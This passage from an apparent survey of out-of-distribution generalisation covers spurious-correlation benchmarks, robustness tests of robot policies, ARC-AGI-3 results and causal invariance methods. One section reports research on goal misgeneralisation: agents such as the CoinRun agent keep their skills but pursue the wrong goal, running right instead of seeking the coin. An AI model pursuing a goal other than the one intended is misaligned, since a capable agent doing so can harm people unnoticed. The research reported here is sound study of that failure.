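The removal still left plenty of other sketches in the training data. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues filtered by style instead, separating photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions. When they trained CLIP without the style used in the test, it lost a large part of its usual performance. Both results make sense if CLIP can recognise a sketch unlike any particular sketch it trained on, but depends heavily on having trained on sketches of some kind. If so, broad data help mainly by including domains that would otherwise be new to the model. This is useful when the web contains similar images, but much less so for a hospital with an unusual scanner.

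Methods that build on pretrained models also have this dependence. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided standard test images by how well the pretrained model already matched them to their class names. Recent methods did very well on the well-matched images, but every method they evaluated struggled on the rest.

### What a rising line can hide

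In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular test sets contain no shift that would lower a network's accuracy for using a spurious cue, so they cannot show whether a method has removed one. They think this gap in the benchmarks, rather than a rarity of harmful spurious correlations, explains why better accuracy in the old domain nearly always brings better accuracy in the new one.

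The coloured digits illustrate the argument. In training, colour predicted the label 85% of the time and shape 75%, but colour's link to the label reversed in the test. Suppose the test had only weakened that link, so that colour was still right 80% of the time. A network that followed colour would lose 5 points of accuracy but still beat one that used only shape. A researcher comparing the two would pick the network with the shortcut, and across many such networks, those that relied more on colour would be more accurate in both domains.

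To expose a shortcut, a test must therefore change the spurious link enough that relying on it reduces accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions for this and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when they hold, but most of the leading datasets they audited still showed it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an example of such a shortcut. A network trained to spot collapsed lungs on X-rays learned to detect chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Such a network could miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for suitable tests in natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change these links in real data.

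"Misspecified" is a strong word for a test set that may represent its users' conditions well. If a hospital's new scanner changes image quality but all the useful cues remain useful, the most accurate network is the right choice, even if it relies on a shortcut. The criticism is stronger when such a test is used to claim that a method removes spurious correlations.

It would also be weaker if harmful correlations really were rare in natural data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such correlations in existing test sets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. They then used a search to pick out examples on which models with higher accuracy in the old domains tended to have lower accuracy.

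In a test set of 71,433 chest X-rays, the search found 55,000 such images. Accuracy in the old and new domains had a correlation of 0.86 over the whole set but −0.60 over the selected images. The overall correlation could still be positive because the gains on the other images were large. If accuracy on 77% of the images falls by one point, accuracy on the remaining 23% has to rise by more than 3.3 points to raise overall accuracy. In a test of toxic-comment detection with language models up to GPT-2, the search found 25,000 such comments out of 52,823. In a test that moves from photographs and paintings to sketches, it found only 250 such images out of 3,929.

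Searching for a negative correlation tends to produce one, so these figures need careful interpretation. The researchers chose the examples using one group of models and measured the correlation on another, which rules out flukes of particular models but doesn't show that the pattern would recur with new patients. The selected examples do have recognisable features. For example, the selected wildlife photographs often showed animals partly hidden or in infrared light, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data. Choosing the images that most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just the hardest ones.

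### Misleading pictures and open problems

Today's multimodal models train on far more varied data than ImageNet networks did, so it is harder to test them on unfamiliar conditions. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues collected 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers picked out the questions where a misleading cue seemed to have caused the error, such as an umbrella on a sunny day when the question is about the weather. For each of these, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without. They kept the question if at least one of three leading models scored at least 30 points lower on the pictures with the cue. This left 124 questions about real images and 1,240 about generated ones.

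All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing on the real images. GPT-4o's 15.3% reflects its role in selecting the initial pool of questions, but the other models had no part in that selection and still scored at most 37.9%. OpenAI's o3 scored 29.0% on the real images and 50.0% on the generated images with misleading cues, compared with 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources as the real images.

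Size alone brought no clear benefit. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 did better than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78.2% to 73.1%) but worse on generated pictures with misleading cues (38.1% to 42.6%). Training on examples that broke the link between misleading cues and answers helped far more. It raised a small Qwen model's score from 35.2% to 78.4% on real images with kinds of cues not included in that training, but lowered its overall performance by about 14 points. The newest models in the study date from April 2025, so the scores don't show how often models from late 2026 make these mistakes.

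Recent models have gone far beyond their training data in another sense, by producing mathematical proofs that no training set contained. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong author djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The year's results include OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well efficient algorithms can approximate the best solution to a problem. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as calling the proof's central construction completely new.

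An open problem has no known answer, but the rules for judging a proposed answer are the same as in every earlier proof, so a system can try many approaches and discard those that fail a check. The umbrella question is easy for a person but hard for a model because a familiar cue is no longer reliable, and the model gets no signal that the cue has misled it. The proofs show that a model can produce new combinations under fixed rules, while SpuriVerse tests what happens when a statistical link changes. Success on the proofs is strong evidence against the view that these systems can only repeat their training data, but it is little help in predicting how a model will read an X-ray from an unfamiliar hospital.

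### How many domains are enough?

"Broader data" can mean more examples or more domains, such as hospitals for tissue images or homes for robots. A million extra tissue patches from the same three hospitals would still represent only three hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, treat domains as random draws from a larger population and ask how many a learner must see.

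If a trained classifier would fail in more than 10% of hospitals, its chance of passing a check at three randomly chosen ones can still be as high as 0.9³, or about 73%. It takes 29 hospitals to bring this chance below 5%. Training a classifier is harder than checking one, because training selects from many classifiers and may select one that happens to suit the hospitals in the training data.

The domain shattering dimension measures how much this kind of luck is possible. It depends on an acceptable error rate, say 30%, and a margin, say 10 points. A group of hospitals is shattered if, however we split it into two sets, some classifier in the family has an error rate below 20% at every hospital in one set and above 30% at every hospital in the other. If three hospitals are shattered, one classifier does well at the first two and fails at the third, while another does well at all three,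 so we can't predict the third result from good results at the first two. The dimension is the size of the largest group that the family can shatter.

Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the number of domains a learner needs. Both limits depend on this dimension, and they differ only by logarithmic factors. The upper limit holds for a version of ERM that minimises the error in the worst training domain instead of the average error. The average can hide complete failure in some domains, since a classifier that is perfect in three quarters of domains and always wrong in the rest has an average error of only 25%.

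The dimension depends on both the classifiers and the domains. If all the hospitals are similar enough, it is 1, however complicated the network. In general it is at most about d log(1/α), where α is the margin and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of individual inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Any family of classifiers that can learn a single domain from finitely many examples can therefore learn to generalise across domains from finitely many domains. But d can be in the millions for a large neural network, so this bound is of little practical use unless the domains are known to have a lot in common.

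The guarantee assumes that some classifier in the family does acceptably well in every domain, and that new domains come from the same population as the training domains. A learner trained on data from enough randomly chosen American hospitals should do well at most others, but the guarantee doesn't cover a field clinic abroad.

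## How do robots and agents perform in places they have never seen?

Unlike a classifier's answer, a robot's movement affects its next input, so one mistake can take the robot into a situation its training data don't cover, where another is more likely. In simulated tests, robot arms that almost always succeed under familiar conditions fail much more often when the camera is moved. Training in more varied places helps a great deal. Software agents playing unfamiliar puzzle games have improved much faster than robots, from scores near zero in early 2026 to nearly 100% by November.

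### How small errors compound

A policy is a rule for choosing an action from the current observation. In imitation learning, a network learns a policy from recordings of an expert, such as a person guiding a robot arm. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded moment as a labelled example, with the observation as the input and the expert's action as the label.

Recordings of an expert cover only the situations that the expert got into. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting problem as covariate shift, in which the robot meets different situations from the expert but the right action in each situation stays the same. The network's own actions cause this shift, unlike the shift between two hospitals.

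Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and never recovers from one. By step t, the probability that it has gone wrong is at most tε. Over a task of H steps, the expected number of bad steps is therefore at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + H) ≈ εH²/2.

If the error rate ε is 0.1% and the run length H is 100 steps, that is about 5 bad steps. A classifier with the same error rate would average only 0.1 mistakes over 100 separate images. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the H² term to the learner's inability to get back on track.

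If the robot can recover, losing at most μ steps to each mistake, the total is only about μεH. However, a skilled expert rarely needs to recover, so the recordings contain few examples of it. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) adds them. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes how the learned policy controls the robot, an expert gives the correct actions for the situations it reaches, and the network trains again with these examples included. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reviews a proof that DAgger replaces H² with μH when recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that DAgger is no better than behavioural cloning in the worst case. An expert can show a robot how to correct a crooked grip, but some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone.

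This calculation treats each action as right or wrong. A robot arm's movements vary continuously, so they are nearly always slightly off, and the deviations can grow. If a deviation grows by 10% at each step, one millimetre becomes 117 millimetres after 50 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a learned policy's error in use can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with H, even when the expert's policy is simple.

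Many robot policies now predict a short chunk of actions and carry it out before choosing again. Although the robot doesn't react to anything new in the meantime, this can help, because a learned policy's reactions to its own deviations can make them worse, while a physically stable system tends to damp them if left alone. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, fairly short chunks can keep errors from growing exponentially. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that policies which choose a new action at every step, but from slightly old observations, do about as well as those that use chunks, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making fewer decisions.

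### Stress tests of robot policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. The best models now succeed almost every time.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed seven aspects of these tasks one at a time and tested ten models, several of which were versions of the same model. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on the same altered tasks. Two of the six also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table gives the average success rate in each group.

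| What changed | Ten models, 2025 | Six models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| Camera position or angle | 28.5% | 58.3% |
| Robot's starting pose | 30.5% | 60.4% |
| Image noise and blur | 50.8% | 82.5% |
| Object layout | 60.9% | 80.0% |
| Lighting | 61.0% | 95.4% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Background | 67.5% | 87.8% |

The newer group did better on every change. Different lighting lowered its success rate by only about 2 points, but moving the camera still lowered it by 39 points. The six models were within 1.6 points of each other on the original tasks, but their success rates under camera changes ranged from 40.2% to 72.7%. Scores on the original tasks are of little use for choosing among these six robot policies, because they are too close together and too near the maximum. For many image classifiers, by contrast, accuracy under familiar conditions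 was a good guide to accuracy elsewhere.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot policies with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Without disturbance, five policies succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials, and the other two in 92.5% and 79%. With disturbance, the policies' success rates fell to between 50% and 65% of their original values. The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from 97.0% to 62.7%.

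Blocking part of the camera's view reduced success the most, to 33% of its original level on average. Delaying commands reduced it to 48%, and dropping some commands reduced it to 70%. A late command may no longer suit the robot's position, a problem that doesn't arise when classifying still images.

An average over disturbances depends heavily on which ones the researchers choose and how strong they make them. π0.5 kept about 88% of its original success rate in Wang and colleagues' tests, compared with 65% in Chen and colleagues' tests. Neither figure predicts how often a robot will fail in a real kitchen. All these tests were simulations, and Wang and colleagues warn against using their scores to justify unsupervised use of physical robots.

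### Why the viewpoint matters more than the lighting

Dimming the lights doesn't change where a cup appears in the image, so the same movement still reaches it. But when the camera moves, the cup appears elsewhere in the image, and a policy that has learned to link image positions to arm movements will reach for the wrong place. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for their results. In the terms used for classifiers, a new viewpoint can bring concept shift as well as unfamiliar images, because similar images from two cameras can require different movements.

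Tests that didn't change the images support the idea that geometry matters. When Chen and colleagues added errors to the robot's reading of its gripper position, the policies kept only 39% of their original success on average.

A second camera on the robot's wrist offers some protection, because it moves with the gripper and shows the object from close up. Fei and colleagues compared two versions of the model OpenVLA-OFT. After the main camera moved, the version with a wrist camera succeeded in 59.7% of trials, and the version without one in 16.8%. The wrist view also helps explain why some models perform well when the lighting changes. When the researchers blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

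### Policies that ignore the instruction

Rewording the instructions hurt the ten older models less than most other changes did, but this may not mean that they understood language well. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success barely changed on the LIBERO tasks that involve picking out an object, and fell clearly only on the longer tasks.

Another test kept the scene but changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the soup anyway. The policy had probably learned a shortcut. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the policy can choose the right movements from the picture alone, and ordinary training does little to make it use the words.

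VLA models can respond to language, but their success depends partly on an instruction's exact wording. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding a distracting instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.4% of its original level, so the text clearly affected its movements. Wang and colleagues' six models succeeded between 51% and 82% of the time on a separate set of paraphrased instructions.

A similar shortcut appeared on a real robot. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres. Two models, π0.5 and OTTER, did these tasks almost perfectly but failed when told to rotate the banana. The new demonstrations had paired each skill with only one object, so nothing in them separated the skill from the object. The model proposed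 in the paper handled the swap reliably. It receives the object's location and the name of the skill through separate parts of the network, and it keeps its pretrained vision and language parts fixed.

### Training in more places

A robot policy trained on images from one camera position may fail when the camera moves, and training on more viewpoints should help. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this with π0.5 in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*. They blocked the wrist camera so that the policy had to rely on the camera they moved. After training from one fixed viewpoint, the policy succeeded in 91.1% of trials from that viewpoint and 16.8% from others. Training on images from varied viewpoints raised success from the other viewpoints to 74.7% but lowered success from the original one to 78.7%.

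Their own method did better on both. It shows the network the same moment from two cameras and penalises differences between the movements it predicts. Its success rate was 87.2% from changed viewpoints and 94.2% from the original one. When the paired images came from different moments, success from changed viewpoints fell to 25.8%, so the gain depended on pairing images of the same moment.

Most of these test viewpoints were of the same kinds as those in training, so the test was easier than one in a truly new setting. But the method also helped with some camera positions outside the training range. On a real robot doing three tabletop tasks, it raised the success rate from 53.3% to 74.4% when the camera was in places not used in training.

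A robot in a new home encounters different furniture, objects and layouts, as well as different views. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin, Hu and colleagues varied the number of places where they recorded demonstrations, then tested real robots in new places. Performance followed roughly a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of places removed about the same fraction of the remaining shortfall. Performance therefore rose quickly at first and then more slowly as places were added. Recording more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping much. Four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations in many places, and the policies trained on them for two tasks reached about 90% success in new environments with new objects.

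Physical Intelligence found a similar curve for household chores when it introduced π0.5 in 2025. With training data from about 100 homes, the robot did about as well in new homes as a comparison model whose training had included those homes. The shift gap had nearly closed, although the robot still made mistakes. Data from other kinds of robot also helped, since performance dropped when the company removed it.

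These results are consistent with the poor ones under camera changes. A policy can work in new kitchens if its training covered many kitchens, and still fail when someone mounts its camera differently.

### When quieter training helps

Training conditions don't always have to match the conditions of use. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) studied agents playing simple versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. The agents were trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Some versions of the games were noisy, meaning an action occasionally led to a result the ordinary rules would not allow.

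The researchers trained one agent in the ordinary game and another in the noisy game, then tested both in the noisy game. Across 60 variations, the agent from the ordinary game often scored higher. This could also happen with more natural changes to the game. In PacMan, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts.

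The best possible policy for the noisy game must do at least as well in that game, on average, as any policy from the quiet game. So the effect must come from how agents learn within a limited amount of training. Noise makes it harder to tell whether an action was good or just lucky.

Bono and colleagues found that agents trained in a quieter game tended to outperform agents trained in the noisy one when both had tried nearly the same actions in the same situations. They tended to do worse when the quieter game left out situations that mattered in the noisy one. The evidence for this explanation is mixed, because the correlations the paper reports have the opposite sign from the one its definitions imply. Most of the experiments also used small games and agents that store a separate value for each action in each situation, so it is unclear how far the effect extends to large networks or real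 robots.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In most of the failures described so far, the robot can no longer do its task. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation.

The main example is CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, but the levels otherwise varied, so the agent learned to handle layouts it had never seen.

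Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not determine which one the agent learned. The pictures of stars and moons were ambiguous in the same way.

This failure can be hard to see from success rates alone. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which collected it in 55.5%. An agent running right often hits the coin by accident, and the trained agent kept going right when it missed the coin.

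It may seem odd to attribute a goal to a network that just runs to the right. Langosco and colleagues offer a definition that depends only on behaviour. Let τ be the sequence of situations and actions in the new setting. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

The left side is the probability of that behaviour if the policy is pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards. The right side is its probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule, averaged over possible rules. A character that stumbles around at random would fail this test, while one that skilfully crosses a level to reach its end should pass. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal internally. It is hard to apply outside small examples because the result depends on which rewards and rules one considers likely beforehand.

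More variety in training reduced the problem, but the amount needed differed between tasks. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less success with a maze game in which a mouse looks for cheese. During training they placed the cheese within a region around the top right corner, and the agent kept heading for that corner unless the region was quite large.

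They argue that this kind of failure may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm while pursuing the wrong goal. The results from the games support the first part of the argument, that an agent can remain skilled while pursuing the wrong goal. The amount of harm depends on what the agent can do and whether anyone notices the failure.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

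ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out by experiment what the controls do, what the aim is and how to achieve it. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games and 110 that the organisers withhold for testing.

The score rewards learning from few actions. If a typical person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

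(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person scores only 25%. A game's score is a weighted average over its levels, and the overall score is an average over games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the overall score can't exceed 100%.

Earlier in 2026, leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. Some other recent models scored far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.1%.

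Part of the rise came from letting models remember more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for that model from September. It scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 100% score for GPT-6.2 also used a set-up that preserved earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes similar changes that had tripled an earlier model's score. Some of the low scores from early 2026 therefore reflected poor memory as well as poor learning.

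Reading the pictures may have been another obstacle. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as short strings of text, keeping the logic as close to the original as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, cleared every level of the text versions.

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation and used them to plan. This is relevant to the later question of whether adaptable systems must learn causal models. This kind of adaptation doesn't require the largest models or any change to a network's weights. The agent described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.6% on a competition's public leaderboard, using an openly available model on a single graphics card. It learned each game only by testing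 ideas about the rules and keeping notes.

A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen has a harder problem in some respects than an agent in these games. In the games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so an agent can test a guess and trust the answer. A robot gets noisy measurements, has to act in time, and may not be able to undo an experiment that goes wrong. ARC Prize cautions that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Models that master the games might still help robots by planning and by noticing unexpected events, but the game scores don't measure how well a robot arm would carry out the plan.

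## Why should causal structure help a model generalise?

More varied training data help classifiers and robots, but nobody can collect data from every hospital or kitchen in advance. Another approach is to look for a relationship that stays the same when conditions change, and in causal theory a candidate is the relationship between an outcome and its causes. If the causes produce the outcome in the same way everywhere, a model that predicts the outcome from them should also work in new domains. When the assumptions hold, this guarantee applies to worst-case performance, and a model can often do better by also using features that are not causes. The approach is harder to apply to images and text, because the raw inputs are pixels and words rather than causes.

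### The argument, premise by premise

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and random noise. Suppose pneumonia depends on a patient's age and lung damage, and an X-ray's appearance depends on pneumonia and the scanner. An intervention, such as a switch to a new scanner, replaces one or more equations.

Let Y be the quantity to predict. The argument has three premises:

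1. Replacing one equation leaves the others as they were.
2. Domains differ only through interventions on variables other than Y.
3. The inputs include every direct cause of Y, and no hidden confounder influences both those causes and Y.

It follows that the equation for Y is the same in every domain. If the noise is simply added, the equation has the form

Y = f(direct causes) + noise,

where neither f nor the distribution of the noise changes. A model that has learned f then has the same expected squared error everywhere, namely the variance of the noise.

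The causes have to be direct, as Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) point out in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Suppose smoking leads to pneumonia only by damaging the lungs. If one region adopts a drug that protects smokers' lungs, smoking becomes a weaker predictor of pneumonia there, while lung damage predicts it as well as before.

Each premise can fail. For example, American states can adjust some of the eligibility rules for food stamps, so the mechanism behind Y can differ between states. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) analyses a different problem, caused by hidden confounders. An intervention on the inputs X doesn't change the distribution of Y given both X and the confounder, but it can change the distribution of Y given X alone, which is the only one of the two that the model can learn.

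Even if all three premises hold, f can be learned from the training data only over the range of inputs they cover. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalising beyond that range requires strong assumptions about the shape of f, for example that it continues in a straight line. Knowing the causes of Y is enough to choose the inputs, but not to work out how f continues outside that range.

### A guarantee about the worst case

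Call a set S of features invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every domain. Under the three premises, the direct causes are such a set. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider the predictor that returns the average of Y given the features in S. They prove that it minimises

max over Q of E[(Y − f(X))²], with (X, Y) drawn from Q,

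where Q ranges over all domains in which the distribution of Y given S is the same as in training. This is called a minimax result, because the predictor minimises the maximum error.

When the noise is additive with variance σ², the invariant predictor has error σ² in every allowed domain. In one of these domains, all the other features are random numbers unrelated to Y. No predictor can have an error below σ² there, so none can have a lower worst-case error than the invariant predictor.

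The proof depends on a domain in which everything outside S is useless. If such domains never occur in practice, the theorem gives no reason to ignore the other features. The theorem also assumes that the invariance extends to the new domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that we can't test this assumption with training data, though they believe that no useful guarantee is possible without one like it.

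### A worked example

Suppose that

Y = X₁ + noise of variance 1,

X₂ = Y + noise of variance v,

so X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. In training, v = 1. Predicting Y with X₁ alone gives a squared error of 1 in every domain. But in training X₂ is just as good a guide to Y as X₁ is, and their noises are independent, so the best predictor is the average (X₁ + X₂)/2. Its error is half the difference between the two noises, which has variance

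(1 + v)/4.

The average has an error of 0.5 in training, half that of the causal predictor. Their errors are equal at v = 3, so the causal predictor has the lower error only once the noise variance has more than tripled. At v = 9, the average has an error of 2.5.

The table also includes a predictor that gives X₂ a weight of only 0.1. The last column shows the lowest possible error for someone who knows v and chooses the weights to match.

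| v | X₁ | (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.9X₁ + 0.1X₂ | Best weights for this v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 1 | 6.5 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

The last column never reaches 1, so X₂ always carries some useful information. The harm comes from keeping a weight that suited the training domain.

If we know that v will never exceed 9, the cautious predictor has the lowest possible worst-case error, 0.9, so the causal predictor is not minimax. But if v can grow without limit, any fixed nonzero weight on X₂ eventually produces a huge error. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the causal predictor is the only minimax solution if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction. When interventions are bounded, another predictor may be better, but it can do worse than the causal one if the real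 changes exceed the expected ones, as the cautious predictor does in the example once v passes 19.

A causal predictor can also do better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a similar model in which the strength of the link from Y to its effect varies randomly between domains. If the strength is zero on average, the predictor that leaves out the effect has an average error no higher than a predictor fitted to the pooled data. If the average strength is not zero, leaving out the effect reduces the average error only when the strength varies enough. Whether to use an effect of Y therefore depends on how much its link to Y is likely to change in a given application.

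### Searching for stable features

In practice, nobody may know which inputs are the causes. Invariant causal prediction, the method that Peters and colleagues introduced, uses differences between training domains to find them. A simple version for linear models works as follows:

1. Take every possible set of inputs, including the empty set.
2. For each set, fit one regression to the pooled data, and test whether its errors have the same mean and variance in every domain. Reject the set if they do not.
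3. Return only the inputs that belong to every set that survived.

Suppose v is 1 in one training domain and 3 in another, and X₁ varies more in the second. With enough data, the test rejects both X₂ alone and X₁ and X₂ together, because the link between X₂ and Y has changed. It also rejects the empty set, because Y varies more in the second domain. The only set it does not reject is X₁ alone, so the method returns X₁.

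If X₁ has the same distribution in both domains, however, so does Y. The empty set then survives too, so no input belongs to every surviving set and the method returns nothing. The method is designed to risk missing causes rather than return false ones. With a 5% significance level, the true set of causes survives at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does, everything the method returns is a cause. The method needs at least two domains that differ.

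Peters and colleagues illustrate the idea with gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more when researchers had disabled other genes than when they had not. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the activity of a second gene. The second gene alone could therefore be the cause of the first gene's activity, though this result doesn't prove that it is.

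The method is too cautious for anyone who wants good predictions rather than a list of causes. When all the training domains are identical, it returns no inputs. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the surviving set that predicts best on held-out data. When the domains are identical, their method uses every input. If v did not change during training, the method may therefore include an effect such as X₂, and then fail when v changes later.

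Choosing between several invariant sets is hard for other reasons too. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using all the stable features doesn't always give the lowest worst-case error, and proposes estimating that error for each subset. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) gives an example in which choosing by training error leads to a worst-case error of 3/4, although another predictor has a worst-case error of 2/3.

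The number of sets is another obstacle, since 20 inputs can form about a million. Knowing the causal graph may not help much. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) proves that with d inputs there can be more than 2^(d−1) sets that might be best in a new domain, even if all but one of the inputs are direct causes and we know exactly which single mechanism will change. For 20 inputs, that is more than half a million sets.

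### Invariant risk minimisation

An image has too many pixels to search over subsets of them, and a single pixel is rarely a meaningful feature. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, instead trains a network to learn features. In this network, a representation Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction. IRM aims to find the representation with the lowest total training error among those for which a single w is optimal in every training domain.

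In the worked example, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are ½ and ½ when v = 1, but ¾ and ¼ when v = 3, so no single choice is optimal in both domains. If the representation keeps only X₁, the best weight is 1 in both.

Checking this condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem in each domain at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They multiply the network's output f by a number w, fixed at 1, and ask whether changing w slightly would reduce the error in any domain. Training minimises

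Σ [ R(f; P) + λ · (slope of R(w·f; P) at w = 1)² ],

where the sum runs over the training domains and λ controls the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0, this is ordinary empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

If we pool equal amounts of data from the domains with v = 1 and v = 3, ERM gives X₁ a weight of ⅔ and X₂ a weight of ⅓. The slope for this predictor is −2/9 in the first domain and +2/9 in the second, so scaling the output up slightly would reduce the error in the first, and scaling it down slightly would reduce the error in the second. ERM doesn't penalise this conflict, because the slopes cancel in the pooled data. IRM does, because it adds the squares of the slopes, which can't cancel. If X₁ has the same distribution in both domains, a linear predictor can make both slopes zero only by giving X₂ no weight. Always predicting zero also makes both slopes zero, but IRM's error term rules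 it out.

IRM's condition differs from the one that invariant causal prediction tests. *GRIT* (2025) gives an example in which Z takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2, and Y = Z³ in every domain. The slope of the best-fitting straight line still depends on how often each value of Z occurs. It is about 1.9 if Z is ±2 in 10% of cases and 3.9 if it is ±2 in 90%. A version of IRM with a linear classifier would therefore penalise Z, despite its stable relationship with Y, unless the representation first turned Z into Z³.

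Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, in linear models, invariance across enough sufficiently different training domains implies invariance in all domains. The number of domains needed grows with the number of inputs, and is about 100 for a model with 100 inputs and a representation that keeps 10 dimensions. In their experiments, two domains were often enough. They could not extend the proof to non-linear networks.

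### Risk extrapolation

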